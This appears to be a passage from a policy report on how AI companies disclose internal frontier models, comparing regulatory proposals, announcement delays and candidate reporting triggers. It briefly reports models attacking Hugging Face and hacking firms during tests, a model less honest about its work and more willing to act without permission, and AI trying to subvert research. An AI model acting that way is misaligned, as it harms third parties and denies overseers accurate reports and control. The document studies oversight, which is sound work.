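Disclosure at release has the same weakness. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) notes that SB 53 does not define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test. A developer that does less risk assessment therefore has less to include in its summary.

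Regulators could require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much firms learn, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do that. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. An AI company could likewise run every test the regulator requires and omit a more important one.

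### Anthropic's 2026 proposal

By June 2026, Anthropic was calling for much stronger regulation than it had a year earlier. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* states that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments.

Anthropic's full Advanced AI Framework (2026) would require developers to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, with fines for skipping the tests. It would cover companies that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

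System cards would still be due only when a model goes on general release, but developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months. Each report would cover every model they offer to outsiders and any "substantially riskier" model they use internally, and describe material changes in capability since the previous report. An independent evaluator with access to the developer's most capable models would then publish a review, including an opinion on whether the report's redactions were justified.

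If a company's best internal model were automating its research, an honest risk report would probably disclose it, but the public might have to wait for that report. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company that published a risk report at the end of February 2027 could wait until the end of August to disclose its superhuman coder, about when the superhuman AI researcher arrives. Anthropic accepts that reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress accelerates.

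The company would also have some discretion over what to include. Anthropic does not define "substantially riskier", and it treats automated research as a danger mainly because such research could amplify the other three dangers. A developer that thought its safeguards were good enough might conclude that its research model was no riskier than its public ones.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, gives automated research even more prominence. It describes recursive self-improvement, meaning AI development that AI itself accelerates, as potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade.

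Most of the duties it proposes still depend on release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release, but could not block their release. Companies would report safety incidents "involving deployed models", wording that, read literally, might not cover the attack on Hugging Face a month later.

OpenAI concedes that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give governments enough visibility. It therefore wants independent assessors to examine the largest developers periodically. Their first priorities would include progress towards self-improvement and "highly capable internal deployments". Companies would share "appropriate" measurements of self-improvement with the center, but their public reports would describe how they track such progress. The public could therefore learn that a company measures its progress well without learning the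 latest measurement.

OpenAI's blueprint leaves most of the details to policymakers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement and that OpenAI never defines "severe risk". The blueprint does not specify what a transparency report must contain, how often it is due, where companies file it or who settles disputes over redactions. The annual audit would not fill these gaps, because it would check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether its reports are complete. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy of their reports with a regulator.

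The government would develop its measurements with the companies, using data the companies supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement "defines what counts as dangerous". A milestone mandate would have the same problem, since a duty to report automated research requires some way to recognise it.

OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan points out that if Congress did this before the measurements existed, the state rules would disappear while the federal ones could not yet work. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework.

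### The Beyer bill

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, is a purer example of disclosure tied to products. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it in March with Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Sara Jacobs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have a year to write disclosure rules for large AI models, and the rules would apply 90 days later.

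Companies would disclose where their training data came from, how much computing power they used, what limitations and risks they foresee, and how their models score on standard benchmarks. They would also describe the precautions built into their models for questions on sensitive subjects, which include medicine, elections, cybersecurity and biological weapons but not automated AI research.

Beyer told Bloomberg Government (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026) that he didn't want companies to give away their "secret sauce", but that the public should have some insight into how they train and test their models. TechNet told the outlet that its members support federal transparency rules. Neil Chilson, a former FTC official now at the Abundance Institute, thought companies might distrust FTC rulemaking because critics accuse the agency of politicisation.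 Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation saw the bill mostly as a source of new lawsuits.

The bill does not appear to cover unreleased models. It applies to companies that provide "use of or services from" a foundation model and requires them to disclose information on each model they provide. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) also describes the bill as setting requirements for "foundation model deployers". Some disclosures would be due before commercial deployment, so the FTC might learn about a model shortly before its launch. On the most natural reading, though, a company would not have to disclose anything about a model it kept for its own researchers.

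## What developers have held back and what they have announced early

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first appears. Outsiders would learn much more from a prompt-reporting requirement if he is right than if companies usually announce capabilities within weeks. The typical delay is hard to establish because companies rarely say when they first used a model. The table lists eight well-documented cases since late 2024, but only two have known dates for both the capability's appearance inside the company and the first public news of it.

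| Model | First known internal use or finding | First public word | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Undisclosed | December 2024, from OpenAI | April 2025 | About 4 months from announcement to release |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Mid-July 2025 | July 19, 2025, from OpenAI | OpenAI expected to wait "several months" | A few days from result to announcement |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | March 26, 2026, from a leak; Anthropic's own announcement followed on April 7 | Selected partners only | 30 days to the leak, 42 to the announcement |
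| Unnamed OpenAI model | Undisclosed | July 2026 at the earliest, after the attack on Hugging Face | Never; OpenAI deactivated it | Unknown |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed, but before August 7, 2026 | August 7, 2026, from OpenAI | September 3, 2026, first to businesses | 27 days from announcement to release |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Undisclosed | September 28, 2026, from the press | Cancelled | Unknown |
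| "Research" version of Claude | Undisclosed | November 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis | None by November 24, 2026 | Unknown |
| OpenAI model that worked on hundreds of proofs | Undisclosed | By November 2026, with the proofs | None by November 24, 2026 | Unknown |

### Mathematics results from unreleased models

When OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it reported a score of over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different amounts of computing power, so OpenAI's figure wasn't necessarily false, but it was the only one the public had for four months.

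OpenAI announced its olympiad result much faster, in the same week that contestants sat the papers. It had given an experimental model the 2025 problems under the contestants' rules, and three former medallists graded the model's proofs at 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company didn't plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. It also reproduces a comment by Wei's colleague Noam Brown, who wrote that people at a frontier company "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else", but that this result was so new it surprised many researchers at OpenAI.

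Brown's remark is probably the best on-the-record support for Kokotajlo's guess, because Brown worked at the company and was describing the norm while celebrating an exception to it.

Rivalry may partly explain the exception. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had a model with the same score, which the olympiad certified, and announced it two days after OpenAI. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until July 28.

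A company can also hold a model back for ordinary reasons. The OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek later promised a "much better version" of the olympiad model and said that public releases now need a lot of polish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. A model that thinks for hours about one problem might not be much use to the company's own staff either.

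### The Mythos chronology

Mythos is the best-documented case because Anthropic published the date on which its staff got the model. According to Anthropic's system card, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version on February 24, 2026. Tests then revealed the hacking skills that led Anthropic to withhold the model from general release.

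A month later, Fortune (2026) found descriptions of the model in a data store that Anthropic had left open to the public. Anthropic confirmed the model existed, called it "a step change" and said early-access customers were already trying it. The leaked documents were two versions of a draft blog post, identical except for the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Anthropic was evidently preparing to announce the model, so the leak may have brought the news forward by only 12 days.

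Anthropic's eventual announcement of Mythos was unusually detailed. The company published a system card of more than 200 pages, its first for a model it did not plan to sell generally. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, counts only one earlier model that a developer at first kept from the public altogether, OpenAI's GPT-2. Anthropic admits in the card that it found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model. It also concludes that Mythos had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

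Anthropic's regular reporting nevertheless did not cover Mythos at first. Anthropic promises periodic risk reports in its safety policy, and these should cover an internal model if it poses significant risks beyond those of the public models. Anthropic published the first report in February, apparently on the same day that staff got Mythos. The most capable model in the report was Claude Opus 4.6, and the correction came six weeks later. Anthropic may not yet have known how good Mythos was at hacking when it published the report, but it had just held a special review because it expected a powerful model.

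### OpenAI's models in 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best example of voluntary disclosure. In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The disclosure is close to what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, and OpenAI made it before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, confirms that Astra reached the threshold.

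Still, OpenAI made this announcement in unusual circumstances. It had recently paused much of its model development for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, as Seetharaman reports for Reuters. It also planned to sell Astra, so it would soon have had to describe the model's abilities anyway.

OpenAI had no such reason to discuss a model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Fortune (2026) reported in September that this unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. The public knows about the model only because of its role in the attack.

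The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra through the press. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI had been days or weeks from launching the model. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had done and more willing to push ahead without permission. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had decided not to release the model. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, also gave the Journal an interview. The company was quite open once a reporter had the story, but it is unknown whether it would have said anything otherwise.

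Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. It is unclear from this statement whether staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra. Because OpenAI cancelled the release, California's law would not have required a public transparency report on the model.

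### How long the delays were

In the two cases where both dates are known, the delay was well under Kokotajlo's minimum of three months. It was a few days for the olympiad result and 42 days for Mythos. The 42 days leave out the training period, when Anthropic first saw signs of what the model could do, so the true delay was somewhat longer.

The public often hears about a model before customers can use it. OpenAI announced o3 about four months before releasing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI also spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Both delays fall within Kokotajlo's range, but his guess was about announcements, and GPT-4 is an old example.

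The recent dates suggest that companies announce some headline capabilities sooner than Kokotajlo expected, though there are only two cases. A delay of several weeks also matters more than it used to. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a developer makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months at the old rate.

The known delays are also likely to be shorter than the typical delay, because outsiders can measure a delay only after it ends. Suppose companies announce five models after six weeks and keep another five secret for a year. After six months, the public record would show an average delay of six weeks, while the true average would be 29 weeks. Models that companies never mention would be missing from the record even after the year ended.

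### How far ahead the internal models are

The olympiad provides the clearest numerical comparison between released and unreleased models. When researchers gave the same problems to publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, none scored more than 13 points out of 42, according to Gizmodo. Bronze required 19, and the two unreleased models each scored 35. Some of that gap may come from how long the models could run, since OpenAI's ran for hours.

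A publicly available model matched OpenAI's gold-level result within months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, whose weights anyone can download, on November 27, 2025, according to ShiZhen AI in *DeepSeekMath‑V2 Scores 118/120 on Putnam and Achieves Gold‑Level IMO Performance*. That was 131 days after OpenAI's announcement. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's model reached gold on the 2025 olympiad problems. By the following year's olympiad, OpenAI's public GPT-5.6 Sol could score a perfect 42, according to the software company Cline.

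Nobody outside the companies has comparable figures for more general ability. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The index needs published scores, so it cannot include a model that only its developer has tested. The companies have given descriptions instead of figures. Anthropic called Mythos "significantly more capable" than Opus 4.6, and OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in similar terms.

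### What employees and researchers report

The boldest claim about the gap between public and unreleased models comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story published in November. More than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Mills also reports that many employees no longer believed this could be done, and that some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models internal or stop training new ones.

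Mills cites many sources, and the company replies he quotes do not contradict them. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mathematical results also support the sources. An Anthropic mathematician used the research version of Claude to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. But the sources gave no test scores or dates, and it is unclear how many of them had used the models. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The story is therefore good evidence that the gap is large, but it tells us little about how long the gap lasts.

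Even well-connected outsiders miss much of what goes on inside AI companies. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, by a safety researcher who often talks to company staff, estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between such an outsider and the chief executive. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the general public knows very little.

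Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. One thought a company would keep its best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. Others saw pressures towards openness, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. Those pressures would help explain why the news of Mythos and the olympiad result came out quickly.

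The reports of missing safeguards come instead from Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, an October article in Fortune that quotes two named researchers from the think tank GovAI, Alan Chan and Sam Manning. Chan said that for models inside the companies, "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He said this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any. He also inferred from the incidents that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models.

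The companies' own statements are stronger evidence than Chan's. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test in which its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. Switching safeguards off makes sense in a test of hacking ability, because a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. These admissions show that companies sometimes run powerful models with weaker protection than customers' versions have, and that the models can then escape, but they don't show that staff use models this way for everyday work.

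### Which news companies volunteer

The companies were the first to disclose the news in five of the eight cases. Four of those disclosures showed a model's mathematical ability, and the fifth concerned GPT-6 Astra, a product that OpenAI was about to sell. The public learned of one of the other three cases through a leak, one through an attack and one through a newspaper.

Mathematical results are easy to announce because a proof or a medal is simple to understand, impresses customers and recruits, and frightens few people. OpenAI's olympiad announcement looks mainly like publicity, since nobody outside the company had to prepare for a model that could solve olympiad problems. It was still informative. Brown wrote that "today, everyone gets to see where the frontier is", which was roughly true for mathematics.

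Announcements about a model's hacking abilities can serve as both warnings and advertising. The Mythos announcement came with a programme that gave organisations responsible for important software access to the model to find and fix flaws. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly gave businesses access first so they could deal with vulnerabilities. Through these announcements, both companies also told potential customers that they had an exceptionally powerful model. Their motives may not matter much, because the warning was useful either way. The warning could also hardly have stayed private, since a company can't recruit dozens of partners to fix their software without explaining why.

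None of this helps much with automated research. A company can use an AI researcher entirely in-house, and announcing it might invite regulation. Both companies have published some figures on how much AI helps their research, but they choose which figures to publish and when. There is no public account of how well either of the two models behind the recent proofs does AI research. Voluntary disclosure has worked reasonably well for impressive results and for dangers that companies needed help with, but the record gives less reason to expect prompt announcements of embarrassing or commercially sensitive news.

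### The record that would settle the dispute

A short list of dates would be enough to test Kokotajlo's guess properly. For every frontier model it has trained since 2024, a company would give the dates when staff first used it, when a test first showed it had reached a listed capability, and when officials, the public and customers heard of it. The list would have to include models the company cancelled or never meant to release, because those are the ones missing from the public record. Anthropic has already published the first of these dates for Mythos.

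*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclose the stages of a model's release, which can include a period of internal use. But the stages alone don't show how long each lasted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the public and policymakers know particularly little about internal models.

Companies would also have to disclose test scores along with dates, because a model kept internal for a year might be no better than the company's public ones. Each company could run its best internal model and its best public model on the same tests every quarter, with the same computing power per question. The results would quantify the broad comparison that Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend a risk report whenever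 a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If those reports also recorded which safeguards were switched on, they would show whether the failures seen in testing also occur in ordinary work.

Companies could give the recent entries to an auditor in confidence and publish them a year later, when they would reveal little of commercial value. If nearly every important capability had become public within a few weeks, a new duty to disclose would do little more than guarantee that this continued. If the list showed many delays of six months, or several powerful models that nobody outside the companies had heard of, then Kokotajlo was right and the cases now on record are the exceptions.

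## What should trigger a report

A company can report a milestone promptly only if it can tell when a model has reached it. The superhuman coder in AI 2027 is easy to describe, but no standard test shows when a model has become one. A legal duty needs a trigger that a company can apply to its own records and an outsider could check afterwards. The main candidates are a threshold in the developer's safety framework, a benchmark score, a measure of how much research AI does, the model's lead in capability over the developer's released models, and a general measure of ability such as perplexity.

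### Thresholds in safety frameworks

Ball and Kokotajlo's 2024 proposal and the provision that California dropped both relied on thresholds that developers write themselves. Those thresholds differ widely for automated research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of model, such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and the company could sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

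Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. It first described this as the ability to "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year", then clarified in April that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical levels for machine-learning research at the point where a model's abilities, if the company managed them badly, could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks".

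Anthropic's clarification makes a large difference. If better algorithms account for half of AI progress, as AI 2027 assumes, AI that doubles the pace of algorithmic progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to double the overall pace, and nine times as fast to reach OpenAI's fivefold figure.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain would therefore reach Anthropic's threshold in January 2027, two months before the superhuman coder. It would reach OpenAI's fivefold pace in June but would then have to show that it could sustain that pace. It would meet OpenAI's other test, the superhuman research scientist, in August or September. Under these different thresholds, two companies with the same model could honestly report it more than half a year apart.

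A doubling is also hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment. METR's baseline may not match Anthropic's, but that figure is close enough to the threshold that two careful assessors could disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

For now, the companies make these judgments themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's latest version, finds that the company relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The company commits to a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, so it decides when to assess a model that stays in-house.

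Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Requiring a report at the alert threshold would give outsiders earlier notice. But the company may move the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from the critical level.

Developers also have reason to read their thresholds narrowly because they have attached burdensome duties to them. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The July attack on Hugging Face led to a dispute over this threshold. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks might require a more severe kind of vulnerability than those its models had exploited. Peter Wildeford replied, in effect, that if this attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

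A lower standard of proof would help. A law could require a report whenever a company cannot confidently rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and let the company explain its doubts in the report. OpenAI in effect used this standard for GPT-6 Astra when it announced its doubts about the model's cyber capabilities the day after forming them. Anthropic, by contrast, determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, while admitting that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

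### Benchmark scores

Kokotajlo wanted to tie disclosure to benchmarks. This is the simplest kind of trigger, since a company reports once a model scores at least a given percentage on a named test. An outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat the test, and the rule contains little wording to dispute.

But benchmarks go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too highly for the test to separate them. Test questions also leak into training data, which raises scores without raising ability. If lawmakers took a year to pass a bill and the regulator took another to apply it, every frontier model might already have passed the test.

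The available tests also cover the easier parts of research. CSET held a workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Its report ranks research tasks from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and it warns that there may be little data on those tasks until shortly before AI can do all of them. A company could therefore report a near-perfect engineering score even if its model could not identify which experiments were worth running.

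Time horizons avoid some of these problems. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best figure at the time it was written was one hour and ten minutes at an 80% success rate. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum. CSET rates long tasks as especially valuable and especially feasible to track. But someone has to build longer and longer tasks and establish how long people take to do them. If the trigger is a month of work, evaluators may need experts to spend a month on each task.

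Long tasks can also be tidier than real research. CSET points out that real research has vague goals and depends on a lot of context and other people, while test designers prefer tasks they can specify and grade. Sarma and colleagues recommend private test sets and questions that evaluators replace every month. These measures would make cheating harder and delay saturation, but a regulator would have to decide whether 80% on this month's questions meant the same as 80% on last year's.

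### How much of the research AI does

A trigger could instead depend on what happens inside the company. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Their proposal leaves open what to count and what "automates" means.

How a rule defines AI's share of research work can determine whether a developer has to report. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) relays Anthropic's report that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At the level of "AI collaborates" or higher, the share is above 90%. A 50% trigger would therefore require Anthropic to report under the second definition but not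 the first.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate depends partly on which tasks staff choose to give the agents. Staff may assign harder work as the agents improve, which would lower the rate, or learn to avoid tasks that agents get wrong, which would raise it. The estimate also leaves out work that nobody gives to an agent.

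The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose a company's agents did only those two jobs. If monitoring made up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate would be about 36%, and if it made up 80%, the rate would be about 68%. The company could cross a 50% trigger, or stay below it, because of the mix of tasks alone, without any change in its models.

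Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated research, including test results, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, and computing costs as a share of research spending. Each has drawbacks. Surveys are easy to run, but people misjudge how much AI helps them. The number of researchers might even rise until just before full automation, because people become more valuable while they do the few things AI can't. A year-on-year fall in the computing power needed for a given score measures progress more directly, but it doesn't show that AI caused the improvement.

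They consider four metrics promising for reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI tries to subvert research, how companies divide computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The first two would require new definitions and monitoring, while the other two rely mostly on records a company should already have.

Another of their metrics, a list of what AI systems may do with different levels of human approval, could make an especially good trigger. For example, a company would report when it first let a model launch large training runs or change its successor's training data without a person approving each step. Someone has to grant the permission, so the event has a date. Withholding permission to avoid a report would also slow the company's research. A company could cheat by keeping a human approver who accepts everything, so the report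 would have to include how often approvers refuse or change the AI's plans.

Counting approvals would still not measure whether anyone understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people failed, work that depended on the research would stop until they had fixed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues intend these audits as a brake on development, but repeated failures could also trigger a report, because they would reveal a loss of human control over research, which a capability test could miss.

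### A lead over released models

A company can also compare its internal models with the ones it sells. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a "substantially more capable or riskier model" internally. They don't attach a number to "substantially", but they give a procedure in three questions:

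- Is the internal system riskier than anything the developer has released? It could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have undergone a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out.
- Has the change undermined the previous argument that internal use is safe?
- If not, have three months passed since the last report?

Adding one tool or fixing a bug would not normally put a system in scope. But many such changes can add up to a much more dangerous system, and the quarterly report is meant to catch them. This is a sensible answer to Kwon and Casper's example of a system that a company modifies every day.

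The developer makes the comparison, but it does not have to invent a method. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, lists comparisons with earlier models as a common type of assessment. Anthropic has already used such a comparison to decide when to report. When it became hard to judge whether a model had crossed its research threshold, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5.

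A regulator could set a numerical threshold for the comparison, for example by requiring a report when the best internal model's time horizon is at least twice that of the best public model. Evaluators give both models the same test, so many errors in the test affect them equally. This trigger also stays useful for longer than a fixed score, because the best public model keeps improving and evaluators can switch to a harder test without choosing a new absolute threshold.

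Its main limitation is that it measures secrecy more than danger. A company that releases its best model immediately never has a lead, even if that model automates most of the company's research. A company could also give a model to a few customers and claim to have released it, so the rule would have to define a public model as one that is generally available. If a company releases a model to avoid a report, outsiders can at least test it, but a general release of a model like Mythos might be more dangerous than keeping it secret.

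### Perplexity

The newest candidate is perplexity, a measure that came up in a debate about slowing AI down. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick for these limits. A company could also use it to decide when to report.

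Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

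Companies can quickly compute a model's perplexity on any text, and it changes smoothly as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can use it during training, before ordinary benchmarks become informative. A perplexity trigger could therefore give notice of a strong model before staff begin to use it. Companies would have to agree on a secret set of texts and adjust for differences in how they divide text into tokens.

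Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results, which can make it much better at research without making it better at predicting text. A company near the limit could stop improving the model's predictions and put its computing power into reinforcement learning.

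This is a serious objection to using perplexity alone. A company wouldn't have to cheat, since reinforcement learning is already a common way to improve models. It is also unclear what change in perplexity would correspond to automated research.

### One developer, five reporting dates

The triggers can occur far apart, as a hypothetical developer's timeline shows. In January, the developer's best model is already public. In February, it finishes the main training of a stronger model. Staff start using that model in March, and customers get it in July. In September, staff start using another model, which the company made from the same base with much more reinforcement learning and doesn't release.

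The company applies these five rules every month:

- **Framework:** AI has at least doubled the overall rate of AI progress, as in Anthropic's threshold.
- **Benchmark:** the best model scores at least 85% on a test of research engineering.
- **Research share:** AI leads at least 50% of research work.
- **Lead:** the best internal model has at least twice the time horizon of the best public one.
- **Perplexity:** the figure has fallen by at least 10% since January.

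Bold figures mark the months in which the company crosses a threshold.

| Month | Speed of progress | Test score | Research AI leads | Time horizon in hours, internal / public | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.3x | 72% | 20% | 10 / 10 | 6.0 |
| February | 1.3x | 74% | 22% | 11 / 10 | **5.4** |
| March | 1.4x | 83% | 27% | **20 / 10** | 5.4 |
| April | 1.5x | **86%** | 31% | 22 / 10 | 5.4 |
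| May | 1.5x | 88% | 35% | 24 / 10 | 5.4 |
| June | 1.6x | 90% | 39% | 26 / 10 | 5.4 |
| July | 1.6x | 91% | 43% | 28 / 28 | 5.4 |
| August | 1.7x | 92% | 47% | 30 / 28 | 5.4 |
| September | 1.8x | 95% | **52%** | **60 / 28** | 5.4 |
| October | 1.9x | 96% | 57% | 66 / 28 | 5.4 |
| November | **2.1x** | 96% | 61% | 72 / 28 | 5.4 |
| December | 2.3x | 97% | 65% | 78 / 28 | 5.4 |

The first report would come in February under the perplexity rule and in November under the framework rule. If the company had copied OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speedup instead of Anthropic's doubling, it would not have reached the threshold that year.

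The model that staff get in September is the more important one, because it doubles the internal time horizon and stays secret. Its perplexity is unchanged, since it has the same base model. The benchmark trigger was already met in April, and by September scores on the test have little room left to rise. Only the lead and research-share triggers require a report that month.

The November date is also very uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic ran from 65% to 150% of its central estimate. An assessor with the same uncertainty could place the doubling as early as March, when the central estimate is 1.4 and the high end is 2.1. At the low end, the company would not have doubled its pace by December. The other dates depend on the thresholds the regulator sets. Raising the benchmark threshold from 85% to 90% would delay that report from April to June.

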